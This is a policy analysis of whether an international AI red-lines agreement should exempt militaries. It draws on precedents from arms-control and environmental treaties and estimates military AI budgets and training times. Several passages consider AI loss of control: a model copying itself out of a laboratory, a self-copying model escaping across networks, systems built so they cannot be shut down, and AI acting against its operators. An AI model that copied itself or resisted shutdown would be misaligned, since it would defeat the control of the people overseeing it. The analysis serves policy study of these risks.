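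The convention's preamble expresses an understanding that states will protect their military material stringently anyway. Armies do have good reasons to guard warheads, but in 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences of the complex in Tennessee where the United States stores its highly enriched uranium. Lugar and Bieniawski argue that terrorists will go wherever protection is weakest, whether the material is civilian or military.

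### Climate and mercury

The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set emission limits for rich countries. An accompanying decision let them exclude from their totals fuel for international flights and shipping, and emissions from multilateral military operations under the UN Charter. The Pentagon had wanted these exclusions, and the chief American negotiator, Stuart Eizenstat, later told senators that the military had got everything it asked for.

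The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, even though the treaty's military exclusions had met the Pentagon's objections. Other objections kept the country out. Months before the final talks, the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that spared developing countries from limits or would seriously harm the American economy.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 does not automatically exclude military emissions, but in practice each government decides how much of them to report. The agreement has had 194 parties since the United States left in January 2026. Two British organisations, Scientists for Global Responsibility and the Conflict and Environment Observatory, estimated in 2022 that armed forces cause about 5.5 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. The estimate is rough because few armed forces publish usable data.

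The 2013 Minamata Convention on mercury bans a list of products containing the metal but excludes those "essential for civil protection and military uses". Nobody outside a government reviews what is "essential", so the exclusion is in practice self-judging. About 150 states and the EU have joined the convention, and the United States was the first. There seems to be no global estimate of military mercury use, but it is probably small compared with use in small-scale gold mining, which causes more than a third of mercury emissions to the air. The military exclusion does not affect that mining.

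### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) allows the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China to keep nuclear weapons because they tested them before 1967. All other parties promise never to acquire any, and in return the five promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* lists 191 parties, including North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

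The record is fairly good for the states that gave up nuclear weapons. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine do now. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carried out more than 3,000 inspections in 2024 to check that nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. But North Korea built nuclear weapons, and the IAEA (2026) told its board in June that it had stopped all field inspections in Iran in February.

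The five nuclear powers have a weaker record. American and Russian arsenals shrank a great deal after the Cold War, mostly under bilateral agreements. But SIPRI reports that China is now expanding its arsenal faster than any other country and that Britain has announced a higher ceiling for its own. IPFM reports that France has declared it will use material from its dismantled weapons to build new ones as necessary.

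The NPT system also has a little-known military exemption for states without nuclear weapons. Their standard agreement with the IAEA lets them withdraw nuclear material from inspection for military uses other than weapons, such as submarine reactors. The state must tell the agency how much material it is withdrawing, and inspections resume when the material returns to peaceful use. No state has yet used the exemption, though Australia and Brazil both plan to have nuclear-powered submarines. It is more carefully designed than most exemptions in AI law, because other states would know how much material had left inspection and why.

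### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, binds every party's armed forces and provides for international inspections. It has 193 parties, including the United States, China and Russia, which is as many as the Chicago Convention has. By July 2023 its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. Armies can still use toxic chemicals for permitted purposes, such as testing gas masks or fuelling rockets. A treaty can therefore allow particular military activities without exempting armed forces.

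Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention has been good but not complete. Syria joined in 2013, and investigators later held its air force responsible for sarin and chlorine attacks carried out after it joined. Britain accused Russia of using a military nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018.

The American armed forces gave up little that they still wanted under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 1985, eight years before the treaty opened for signature, Congress had ordered the Pentagon to destroy most of its chemical weapons. Protective suits had made the weapons less useful against a modern army, and nuclear weapons were a stronger deterrent. The treaty is therefore weak evidence that military powers will accept strict limits if the limits come with inspections.

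The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also binds armed forces, and nearly 190 states have joined. President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969, so the United States again promised to give up something it had already abandoned. The Soviet Union made the same promise and then secretly expanded its programme. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and did much of its work through Biopreparat, officially a civilian pharmaceutical organisation.

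In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors who could have checked their account. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility in 1992.

The Soviet programme weakens the case for relying on promises alone to restrain armies. It also casts doubt on the idea that a military exemption would keep civilian and military work apart, because Soviet planners hid military work in the civilian sector even though the treaty covered both. An exemption would have made the work lawful and perhaps less secret, but it would not have prevented the anthrax leak.

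### The exception the United States sought for Korea

The Mine Ban Treaty comes closest to a test of military exemptions, because a major power asked for one and other states refused. Consensus talks in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) had produced only modest limits on mines. In October 1996, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within fourteen months to sign a complete ban (Global Rift, *The Ottawa Treaty at 29*, 2026).

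The United States fully joined the talks only for the last round, in Oslo in September 1997. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Ottawa Landmine Treaty*, it initially wanted to keep using anti-personnel mines on the Korean Peninsula. It also wanted a definition that would permit some of its anti-tank systems, which included anti-personnel mines. The Institute for Policy Studies lists five American amendments, including rights to opt out and to sign with reservations, and says the United States insisted on the whole package.

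In *Remarks on International Efforts To Eliminate Landmines and an Exchange With Reporters*, Clinton (1997) argued that American and South Korean troops needed mines to slow a North Korean attack. He said that about 37,000 American troops and their South Korean allies faced a million North Korean soldiers 27 miles from Seoul, and that the mines lay in marked fields along a border zone with no villages. He also credited the Joint Chiefs of Staff with modifying their position three times to try to reach an agreement.

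This was a good argument on its own terms, since mines in an empty border zone kill few civilians. But an exception for Korea would have given other states with tense borders a reason to ask for one. The American delegation eventually asked instead for a nine-year delay on some provisions, which would have let the United States keep stockpiling mines in Korea. The Acronym Institute reported that Canada's prime minister, Jean Chrétien, telephoned Clinton to explore a deal based on a long delay alone, and that campaigners denounced the idea. The conference refused the delay as well. Axworthy said that the states in favour of a ban "were not prepared to pay any price" for American participation.

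The United States did not join the Mine Ban Treaty but followed much of it for many years. In 2014 President Obama applied the treaty's main prohibitions everywhere except on the Korean Peninsula, according to the Stimson Center. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, notes that the United States used banned mines only once after the 1990s, in Afghanistan in 2002, and transferred none until it sent some to Ukraine in 2024.

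This suggests that a Korean exception might have been enough for some presidents, but not for all of them. Trump loosened the policy in his first term, and in December 2025 Hegseth lifted the geographic limits and let commanders decide where to use self-deactivating mines. If the United States had been a party to the treaty, it would have had to withdraw first. It might never have joined, though, because ratification needs two thirds of the Senate and, as with Kyoto, a treaty that satisfies the Pentagon may not satisfy senators.

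The ban achieved a lot without the United States. Parties have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the number of countries with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024, according to Global Rift. Clinton had spoken of more than 25,000 people killed or maimed each year. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports at least 6,929 for 2025, the highest total since 2020. The older figure was a loose estimate, so the actual fall may be smaller than these numbers suggest.

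### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Mine Ban Treaty on 27 December 2025, according to MAG, a mine-clearance charity. Finland followed on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. All five cited the threat from Russia. Abramson calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty and reports that Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to manufacture mines again.

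In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the Mine Ban Treaty during the war, rather than withdrawing from it. Landmine Monitor (2025), the research report of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, calls the attempt unlawful, and the other parties rejected it that December. A party can withdraw with six months' notice, but the withdrawal does not take effect while the state is in an armed conflict, so Ukraine could not leave as Finland, which was at peace, could.

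The treaty had 166 parties before the withdrawals. Human Rights Watch (2026) reported that it has 162, including Lebanon, which became a member in May 2026. Few states left, but they were the ones that thought they were most likely to need the weapon.

An exception for threatened borders, like the one the United States wanted for Korea, might have kept Finland and the Baltic states in the treaty. They would still have had to clear mines elsewhere and could not have exported them. But they would have been free to lay mines along the Russian border, which is what they left to do, so the exception would have preserved the treaty's membership more than its effect.

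### Comparing membership and coverage

| Treaty | Armed forces | Parties | Which of the United States, China and Russia belong | What escapes the rule | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago Convention | Exempt, with a duty of "due regard" | 193 | All three | About 50,000 military aircraft | Rule against shooting at civil aircraft, adopted in 1984 |
| Nuclear material convention | Exempt | 165, of which 138 joined the amendment | All three | About 69% of weapon-usable material | Wider civilian duties; military exclusion kept |
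| Kyoto Protocol and Paris Agreement | Partly excluded under Kyoto; reporting largely optional under Paris | 192 and 194 | China and Russia | About 5.5% of emissions | Automatic exclusion ended with Paris |
| Minamata Convention | Exempt for "essential" products | About 150 | United States and China | Unknown, probably little | None |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Five states may keep nuclear weapons | 191, counting North Korea | All three, among the five | Arsenals of the five and of four other states | Made permanent in 1995 |
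| Chemical Weapons Convention | Bound | 193 | All three | Syrian attacks after joining | None |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Bound | Nearly 190 | All three | Secret Soviet programme | None |
| Mine Ban Treaty | Bound | 162 | None | Mines of the states outside | Five withdrawals |

If the Paris Agreement is used to represent the climate treaties, the four agreements that exempt armed forces average about 175 parties, and the three that bind them average about 180. Wide membership therefore doesn't require an exemption. Favourable treatment of US armed forces was also not enough to secure lasting US membership in either the Kyoto Protocol or the Paris Agreement.

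But the comparison can't show how an exemption would affect any one treaty. The agreements that exempt armed forces regulate mostly civilian activities, while those that bind armed forces ban weapons, and a weapons ban that exempted armed forces would ban little. The table has no two treaties on the same subject that differ only in whether they exempt armed forces.

States may also join a treaty because it requires little of them. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in a 1996 article, *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require only what the states would have done anyway. The American decisions to give up biological and chemical weapons before signing the bans fit this argument. So does the American refusal to join the Mine Ban Treaty, which required more than the United States was prepared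 to give.

The cases here are all prominent treaties that governments managed to agree on, not a random sample. Including failed negotiations would make binding rules look harder to achieve. For example, since the 1990s governments have discussed a treaty to end the production of nuclear material for weapons, but they have never begun serious negotiations. That treaty would bind military programmes, and Pakistan, which still produces such material, has long blocked the talks.

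### Research on flexibility and participation

Political scientists have studied flexible treaties mostly in trade, where governments can measure both the concessions and the exceptions. In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner (2001) analysed escape clauses, which let a government break a rule temporarily when domestic pressure becomes too strong. Governments can't predict that pressure when they sign, so an escape clause makes them more willing to join and less likely to abandon the agreement when the pressure rises.

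Escape has to cost something, or governments would use the clause all the time. Suppose a government gains 2 from breaking a rule in nine years out of ten, and 12 in the tenth year, when the pressure is severe. It will use the clause whenever the gain exceeds the penalty:

- With a penalty of 5, it complies in ordinary years, escapes in the tenth and then returns to the rule.
- With a penalty of 1, it escapes every year and the rule means nothing.
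- With a penalty of 20, it never uses the clause and may leave the agreement altogether when the pressure comes.

States face no penalty for using a permanent military exemption, so Rosendorff and Milner's argument doesn't support one, although supporters of exemptions could easily cite it. The argument supports something closer to the temporary suspension Ukraine wanted, but with a penalty for using it. Even this works best when a breach can be reversed, as when a government lowers a tariff again after a bad year. Mines stay in the ground, and it may be impossible to recall an AI model that has copied itself out of a laboratory.

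Some evidence suggests that flexibility attracts members. Jeffrey Kucik and Eric Reinhardt (2008), in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?*, found that countries with working anti-dumping laws were more likely to join the World Trade Organization and also accepted tighter limits on their tariffs. Such laws let a government use one of the main exceptions to the trade system's rules. The finding supports flexible agreements in general, but anti-dumping duties have to meet conditions that other members can challenge, and a self-judging exemption for armed forces would have no such conditions.

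In *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004), Michael Gilligan showed that the trade-off between an agreement's breadth (how many members it has) and its depth (how demanding its duties are) depends largely on the assumption that every member has the same duties. Many scholars had believed that an agreement could not be both broad and deep, because reluctant states would insist on weaker rules.

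For example, three states might want to cut pollution, with two willing to cut 10 units each and the third only 2. If all must make the same cut, an agreement among the three achieves only 6 units, while the two more willing states could achieve 20 on their own. If each can promise a different amount, all three can join and cut 22 units in total, because the third state adds its 2 without reducing the others' cuts.

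This is a good argument for different duties, but a general military exemption frees every army, including those whose governments would have accepted a limit. The Korean exception was closer to what Gilligan had in mind, since it would have freed one army on one peninsula, and the NPT is closer still. A red line modeled on the NPT would bind most armed forces fully and give the United States and China narrower duties, which many other governments would resent.

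Gilligan's result also matters less when the outcome doesn't depend on the sum of members' contributions. If safety depends on the least careful member, a state that makes little effort can undo what the others achieve, however much they have promised.

### Whether states narrowed exemptions later

Supporters of an exemption who expect to extend the rules to armed forces later can point to the Chicago Convention. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. The next year the parties adopted Article 3 *bis*, which requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. This limit applies to military aircraft, which remained exempt from the rest of the convention.

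States adopted the amendment only after forty years and a disaster, and it took another fourteen years to enter into force. Even with the amendment in force, a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people. In May 2025 ICAO's council found that Russia had failed to meet its obligations under the convention.

Governments have been more reluctant to change the nuclear material convention. When they amended it in 2005, they explicitly excluded military stocks. Other instruments have partly filled the gap. A 2004 Security Council resolution requires all states to protect materials related to nuclear weapons and has no military exemption, though nobody inspects whether states comply. At a 2014 summit, Lugar and Bieniawski report, leaders from more than 50 countries affirmed their responsibility to secure all nuclear material, including material in weapons.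 This political commitment did not change the treaty.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is the most discouraging case. It originally ran for 25 years, so states without nuclear weapons could have demanded faster disarmament as a condition of renewing it. In 1995 they agreed to extend it indefinitely in return for a set of political promises. The five nuclear powers still have a duty to negotiate disarmament, but the other parties gave up their best means of pressing them to do so.

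States eventually closed one large military loophole. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but many governments reserved the right to retaliate with them, and the protocol let states keep stockpiles. The later conventions on biological and chemical weapons also banned possession, and the Chemical Weapons Convention allows no reservations to its articles. That convention came almost seven decades after the protocol, when the main military powers had less use for the weapons.

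These cases don't rule out extending a red line to armed forces later, but they suggest that doing so may take a disaster or a loss of military interest in the technology. Military interest in frontier AI is growing, and the red line is supposed to prevent disasters.

### Which cases resemble frontier AI

How much harm an exemption does depends partly on how that harm accumulates. If armies cause about 5.5 percent of emissions, exempting them leaves that share outside the climate agreements. Similarly, each tonne of mercury or each landmine adds to the damage, so a treaty can do much good even if some governments stay out.

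Nuclear theft is different because a military could protect all but a tiny fraction of its material and still suffer the theft that the convention exists to prevent. The IAEA uses about 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium as its benchmark for one bomb. According to IPFM, about 1,100 tonnes of it are in weapons or available for them, enough for some 44,000 bombs by that measure.

Some red lines for AI are more like the mine ban, in that a partial rule is still worth having. If most governments stopped using AI for mass surveillance, their own populations would benefit even if a few intelligence services elsewhere continued. An exemption would remove roughly the protection that the exempt agencies would otherwise have had to provide.

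A limit on systems that copy themselves is closer to the nuclear material convention, and closer still to the ban on biological weapons. The anthrax in Sverdlovsk did not spread from person to person, so the harm stayed near the laboratory. A contagious agent might have spread much further, and a self-copying model could presumably spread in the same way across computer networks. Compliance by 95 percent of developers would then help little if a model escaped from one of the others.

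The NPT offers some reassurance, because the world has avoided nuclear war since 1945 even though the five nuclear powers kept their weapons. But a warhead does nothing until someone decides to use it, and the threat of retaliation gives leaders a strong reason not to. That restraint would not help much with an AI system that acts against the wishes of the army that built it.

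## What a military exemption would leave uncovered

A military exemption would leave some AI red lines largely intact, but others would no longer apply to anyone. It would do the most damage where no other law binds armed forces. They must already obey humanitarian law and the bans on chemical and biological weapons, for example, but no treaty deals with an AI system that escapes its operators' control.

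The comparison below uses seven of the example limits in the Global Call for AI Red Lines, on the assumption that the exemption also covers intelligence services. Drafters could define the exemption by use (what people do with the AI), by system (what its developer built it for) or by actor (who builds or uses it).

### Nuclear launch decisions

The proposed limit would stop governments from giving AI authority to launch nuclear weapons or make other critical decisions in nuclear command. Only nuclear-armed states could break it, so an exemption by use or by actor would remove it entirely. Under an exemption by system, a general could not hand a launch decision to an ordinary commercial model but could hand it to a system that a contractor had built for the purpose.

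International law restricts the use of nuclear weapons much more than it restricts how leaders decide to use them. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that using nuclear weapons would generally violate humanitarian law, but it reached no conclusion about extreme cases of self-defence. The same law would apply whether a president or a computer ordered the launch. Only political promises, such as the Lima statement, and national rules cover the decision itself. In its defence law for 2025, the US Congress made it policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision, but a later Congress could change that.

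### Autonomous weapons

An exemption by use or by actor would free armies from the ban on weapons that kill without meaningful human control. The ban would still apply to police forces and private security companies, but armies own nearly all such weapons. An exemption by system would keep slightly more of the ban in force, because an army flying commercial drones with commercial software would still have to comply.

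Humanitarian law would still apply to every attack, but most armies would have no specific limit on how much they may leave to a machine. American policy sets no such limit either. When the Pentagon revised its directive on autonomous weapons in 2023, Michael Horowitz, then in charge of the policy, told Breaking Defense that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official said that the human operator and the chain of command are responsible for using any AI tool lawfully. That would help a court decide whom to punish after an unlawful strike, but it does little to prevent such strikes.

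### Mass surveillance

Even a clause that exempts only armed forces would weaken the surveillance limit, because some intelligence services are military. The NSA, which runs most American electronic surveillance, is part of the Department of War.

If the clause also covers national security, an exemption by use would exempt surveillance for that purpose but not ordinary policing. An exemption by actor would go further, because it would cover a listed agency even when the agency helped the police with an ordinary crime. An exemption by system would cover tools built for intelligence services but not face-recognition software that anyone can buy.

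Human rights law would still apply, but it mostly regulates mass surveillance rather than banning it. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights prohibits arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy. The United States is a party, while China has signed but never ratified it. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain's bulk interception of communications had violated the European Convention because it lacked adequate safeguards. The court accepted that a state could run such a programme with better safeguards.

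American rules on AI have also loosened. In his June memorandum, NSPM-11, President Trump told security agencies not to use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", which rules out only what the law already forbids. The Biden-era memorandum it replaced had an accompanying framework that prohibited certain uses outright. EPIC points out that the new memorandum has no equivalent.

### Help with weapons of mass destruction

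The exemption would matter least for chemical and biological weapons. The conventions that ban them also bind armed forces, so an army that used AI to develop a nerve agent as a weapon would break the law even if an AI agreement exempted military uses. The five nuclear powers in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, however, could lawfully use AI to improve their warheads, though they could not help other states acquire nuclear weapons.

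The chemical and biological weapons conventions deal with weapons and the work of making them, but not with the information an AI model can provide. A defence laboratory may study dangerous pathogens to develop vaccines and detectors. The Biological Weapons Convention doesn't clearly prevent it from training a model that could also give instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous. An exempt laboratory could therefore train a model that would break the red line if a company trained it for sale.

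The main danger of such a model is that someone might steal it. The NSA lost control of some of its hacking tools, and in 2017 North Korean and Russian hackers used one of them in WannaCry and NotPetya, two of the most damaging cyberattacks on record. A stolen model could be as useful to the thief as that tool was to those hackers.

Drafters would also have to fix a gap in the civilian rule. The Global Call's example prohibits only the "deployment" of AI systems that help with these weapons, so it might not cover a model that a company builds but keeps in the laboratory. Existing bodies may be able to help. For example, the organisation that enforces the chemical weapons ban began listing ways to misuse AI in a March 2026 report.

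### Large cyberattacks

The Global Call's ban on the uncontrolled release of cyberattack agents would cover at least three things:

- autonomous attacks, from start to finish, on well-defended infrastructure
- finding and exploiting unknown software flaws faster than defenders can fix them
- mass theft of passwords by deception, with tools that novices can use

A military cyber command might want the first two abilities, while the third mainly interests criminals. An exemption by use or by actor would therefore lift the limit only for the best-equipped attackers. Under an exemption by system, a cyber command could use agents that a developer had built for it, but not an unmodified commercial model.

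The UN Charter prohibits the use of force between states, and humanitarian law protects civilian infrastructure during armed conflict. UN members have also accepted a voluntary peacetime norm against damaging critical infrastructure that serves the public. Much hostile activity, including spying and gaining access to a network for later use, falls outside all these rules.

None of them specifies how closely an attacker must control its software. The Russian military aimed the NotPetya malware at Ukraine, but it spread to shipping, drug and food companies around the world and caused an estimated $10 billion of damage. An autonomous agent could spread in the same way. A ban on uncontrolled release would apply before the damage happened, so exempting the military from it would be a serious loss.

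### Self-copying and systems that cannot be shut down

The Global Call's examples of the last two limits prohibit developing the system as well as deploying it. Under all three designs, both limits would still apply to a company that trains a model for the public, but not to a state laboratory that trains one only for the military.

No treaty covers loss of control over an AI system. The nearest precedent is a 1907 convention on naval weapons, which requires floating mines to become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lose control of them, and torpedoes to become harmless once they miss. States have therefore accepted this kind of rule for their own navies, though only for weapons they could easily build to comply.

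General international law offers a little more. A state must not knowingly let its territory, including its military laboratories, be used to harm other states. But other governments could rarely invoke the rule until the harm had happened, and they would have to show what the state knew.

American agencies must use AI that is "controllable", which in the White House memorandum means that they can monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". An agency could meet that standard without being able to stop the system immediately.

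Military needs conflict with the shutdown limit more than with the self-copying limit. Armies want drones that an enemy can't stop by jamming, but if a drone keeps operating after it loses its radio link, its owner can't recall it either. The self-copying limit allows copying that a human has explicitly authorised, so an army could still order its software onto a thousand servers and has less need for an exemption.

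### The red lines side by side

The table lists the rules that would no longer apply under each type of exemption. If an exemption by system also covers modified products, as the one in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act does, it would exempt adapted commercial models from the rules in every row.

| Red line | Lapses if exempt by use | Lapses if exempt by system | Lapses if exempt by actor | Other law that still binds armed forces |
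|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch decisions | Everything | Systems built for nuclear command | Everything | Humanitarian law on using the weapons; no binding rule on who decides |
| Autonomous weapons | All military use | Purpose-built weapons | All use by armed forces | Humanitarian law |
| Mass surveillance | Surveillance for national security | Tools built for intelligence services | All surveillance by listed services | Privacy rights in human rights treaties |
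| Help with weapons of mass destruction | Military weapons research | Models built for weapons laboratories | All work by listed laboratories | Full bans on chemical and biological weapons; limits on spreading nuclear weapons |
| Large cyberattacks | Military and intelligence operations | Purpose-built cyber agents | All operations by listed services | UN Charter; humanitarian law in armed conflict |
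| Uncontrolled self-copying or self-improvement | Training and use for military purposes | Models built only for the military | All models from state military laboratories | No specific treaty; general duty not to harm other states |
| Systems that cannot be shut down | Training and use for military purposes | Models built only for the military | All models from state military laboratories | No specific treaty for AI; old rules for mines and torpedoes |

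### A company and a state laboratory

Suppose a company trains a model and sells it to the public. It then trains the model further on military data and supplies the adapted version to a classified network. Suppose also that a state laboratory trains a second model for the army, and a few years later the army lends it to the health ministry.

| Step | Exemption by use | Exemption by system | Exemption by actor |
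|---|---|---|---|
| Company trains the original model | Bound | Bound | Bound |
| Public uses it | Bound | Bound | Bound |
| Company adapts it for the classified network | Exempt | Exempt only if the clause covers modified systems | Bound |
| Army uses the adapted version | Exempt | Exempt only if the clause covers modified systems | Exempt |
| State laboratory trains the second model | Exempt if its declared purpose is military | Exempt | Exempt |
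| Army uses the second model | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Health ministry uses the second model | Bound | Probably exempt | Bound |

The last column is based on a clause that lists armed forces, intelligence services and their laboratories, but not contractors. If the clause also lists contractors, the company's original training run and public sales could become exempt too. The army could also make the adaptation exempt by buying the original model and having its own engineers retrain it.

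The three designs agree on the original model and on the state laboratory's training run, but they differ on the adaptation. This matters because further training can change what a model can and will do. Suppose the company's tests showed that the original could not copy itself to another computer. The adapted version might have better hacking skills and permission to run programs on its own, so the earlier result would be little evidence that it couldn't copy itself either. Under an exemption by use, nobody would have to repeat the test.

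The health ministry's case shows a weakness of exemptions by system. The second model would stay exempt outside the army because its developer built it for the army. Under the other two exemption designs, the ministry would have to comply with the rules and would face the same difficulty as a police force that takes over an army's model.

An adapted model may also be shared widely within government. NSPM-11 orders the defence and intelligence agencies to set up exchanges for data and models that users can reach from several secure networks.

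### Defence spending on AI

In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), the Department of War asked for $46.0 billion for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure". The money would pay for government-owned computing, some facilities that contractors own and run, regional centres near military commands, and a "strategic training core". The department described its existing clusters of AI chips as fragmented and inefficient, but did not say how many chips it has or wants. It also asked for $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence", whose details are classified.

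The same request includes $53.6 billion for drones, of which $14.4 billion is for defending against them. The remaining $39.2 billion is about three times the previous year's figure for autonomous systems, which Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems* put at $13.4 billion, though the two categories may not match exactly. MeriTalk, a trade news site, puts the 2027 request for AI and joint command systems at $58.5 billion. That total includes the $46 billion, which MeriTalk describes as funding for a multi-year effort.

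These are requests, and Congress may not grant them. The Congressional Research Service (2026) confirms that the department asked for its AI and drone money as mandatory funds, which come from outside the annual spending bills. In July, Lackey reported that leading Republicans on the spending committees doubted there would be a bill to provide the mandatory funds (*The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, 2026). He works for a company that sells planning software to the military and wants Congress to spend more on such software. The Senate's defence bill would move nearly $69 billion of the $350 billion in mandatory requests, about a fifth, into the regular budget, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary (*Defense, 2027*). In October, the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, was still asking for $50 billion for autonomous and robotic systems (Oliverio, *Pentagon needs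 $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, 2026).

The computing programme would also be new. Its equipment budget had received nothing in the two previous years, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure*. Some members of Congress are wary of where such data centres would be built. Picon (2026) reported in *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan* that a House committee added language to its defence bill in June requiring scrutiny of proposed data centres on military bases.

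China does not publish a comparable figure. In 2021 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated from procurement records that the Chinese military spent at least $1.6 billion a year on AI, but the estimate is now very old. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* cites an estimate that all the world's armed forces spent $9.2 billion on AI in 2023 and a forecast of $38.8 billion for 2028. The American request for infrastructure alone is larger than that forecast, so the forecast is either out of date or narrower in scope.

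Military spending is probably a worse measure of the size of the gap in China than in the United States, because Chinese law compels companies to cooperate with state security bodies when asked. The Belfer Center reports that researchers at Xi'an Technological University have already used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to generate military simulations. China also has fewer chips to set aside for its military. Mahmood estimates that China produces about 4 percent as much AI computing power as the United States, and writes that most of the computing power China uses comes from American chips that it smuggles in or uses remotely. The Chinese military therefore seems more likely to adapt companies' models than to train a separate frontier model, at least for now.

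### Models and computers in government hands

Eight AI companies have agreements to supply the Pentagon's classified networks, but the government does not publish how many copies of their models run there or what those copies do. In NSPM-11, Trump ordered agencies to speed up their purchasing so that security staff get models as good as those available to the public. If the agencies succeed, the exempt sector will have frontier models almost as soon as everyone else, regardless of who trained them.

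El Capitan, the best-known government computer for military work, simulates nuclear weapons at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. Its roughly 44,500 AMD processors can also train AI. In October 2025 the US Department of Energy announced plans for a much larger AI machine, Solstice, with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. The department plans to build it with Nvidia and Oracle at Argonne National Laboratory, which does mostly civilian science.

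Solstice could still do exempt work. NSPM-11 directs the Secretary of Energy to apply AI to national security through the Genesis Mission, a programme that connects the department's laboratories, data and supercomputers. If the exemption depended on use, the rules might apply to Solstice on some days and not on others.

Agencies can also use machines that the government doesn't own. In November 2025, Amazon announced that it would invest up to $50 billion in computing for US government customers, including on secret and top-secret networks.

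### How long a training run would take

The time for a training run is the total number of operations divided by the speed at which the machine performs them:

training time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's maximum speed that the training run achieves in practice. The calculation rests on these assumptions:

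- **Size of the run.** Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, one of the largest models of mid-2025. The table assumes that the largest runs have since grown tenfold, to 5 × 10²⁷, roughly in line with earlier growth.
- **El Capitan.** 44,500 chips, 9.8 × 10¹⁴ operations per second each, and 30 percent utilisation, because its designers built it mainly for scientific simulation.
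- **Solstice.** 100,000 chips, 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second each, and 40 percent utilisation, which is about what companies achieve.
- **A new military centre.** This is hypothetical. If the Pentagon spent $20 billion of the $46 billion on one site, at $80,000 per chip including buildings and power, it could install 250,000 chips like those in Solstice.
- **Conditions.** Each machine does nothing else during the run, never breaks down and uses ordinary 16-bit arithmetic.

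For El Capitan and a model like Grok 4, this gives 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (44,500 × 9.8 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3), or about 38 million seconds (442 days).

| Training run | El Capitan | Solstice | New military centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations, the limit in MIRI's draft | 21 hours | 3 hours | 1 hour |
| 10²⁵, where the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk | 9 days | 31 hours | 12 hours |
| 5 × 10²⁶, a leading model of mid-2025 | 15 months | 64 days | 26 days |
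| 5 × 10²⁷, assumed for late 2026 | 12 years | 21 months | 8 months |

The figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. Using 8-bit arithmetic, as many developers now do for part of the work, would cut the times by about half. The times would double if a laboratory could spare only half the machine. Developers also need data, skilled staff, and computing for experiments before the main run.

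Even so, El Capitan can't keep up with the commercial frontier by itself, though it might follow a few years behind. If the computing needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold each year, in three years El Capitan could match the best models of late 2026 with a training run of five to six months. A new military centre of the size assumed here could come much closer to the frontier, but it depends on money that Congress has not provided.

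Adapting an existing model is far easier than training one from scratch. El Capitan, an American government supercomputer, could perform 10²⁵ operations in nine days, enough for a laboratory to give a bought or downloaded model a great deal of further training. An exemption that covers adaptation therefore opens a gap that the American government could use immediately, while one limited to models trained from scratch would take longer to matter.

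### When limits on companies reach armies

Supporters of an exemption can reply that the gap is smaller than these lists suggest, because limits on companies' systems also shape the commercial models that armies buy. In the United States, NSPM-11 tells agencies to adapt commercial or open-source technology, and to customise or develop their own only where a commercial product is unsuitable.

The reply is strongest for countries other than the United States and China. The Belfer Center notes that training costs and export controls on advanced chips stop smaller states from building their own leading models, so they license models from companies instead. A red line that bound perhaps a dozen companies would therefore indirectly affect most of the world's armies, at least where it limits the systems themselves.

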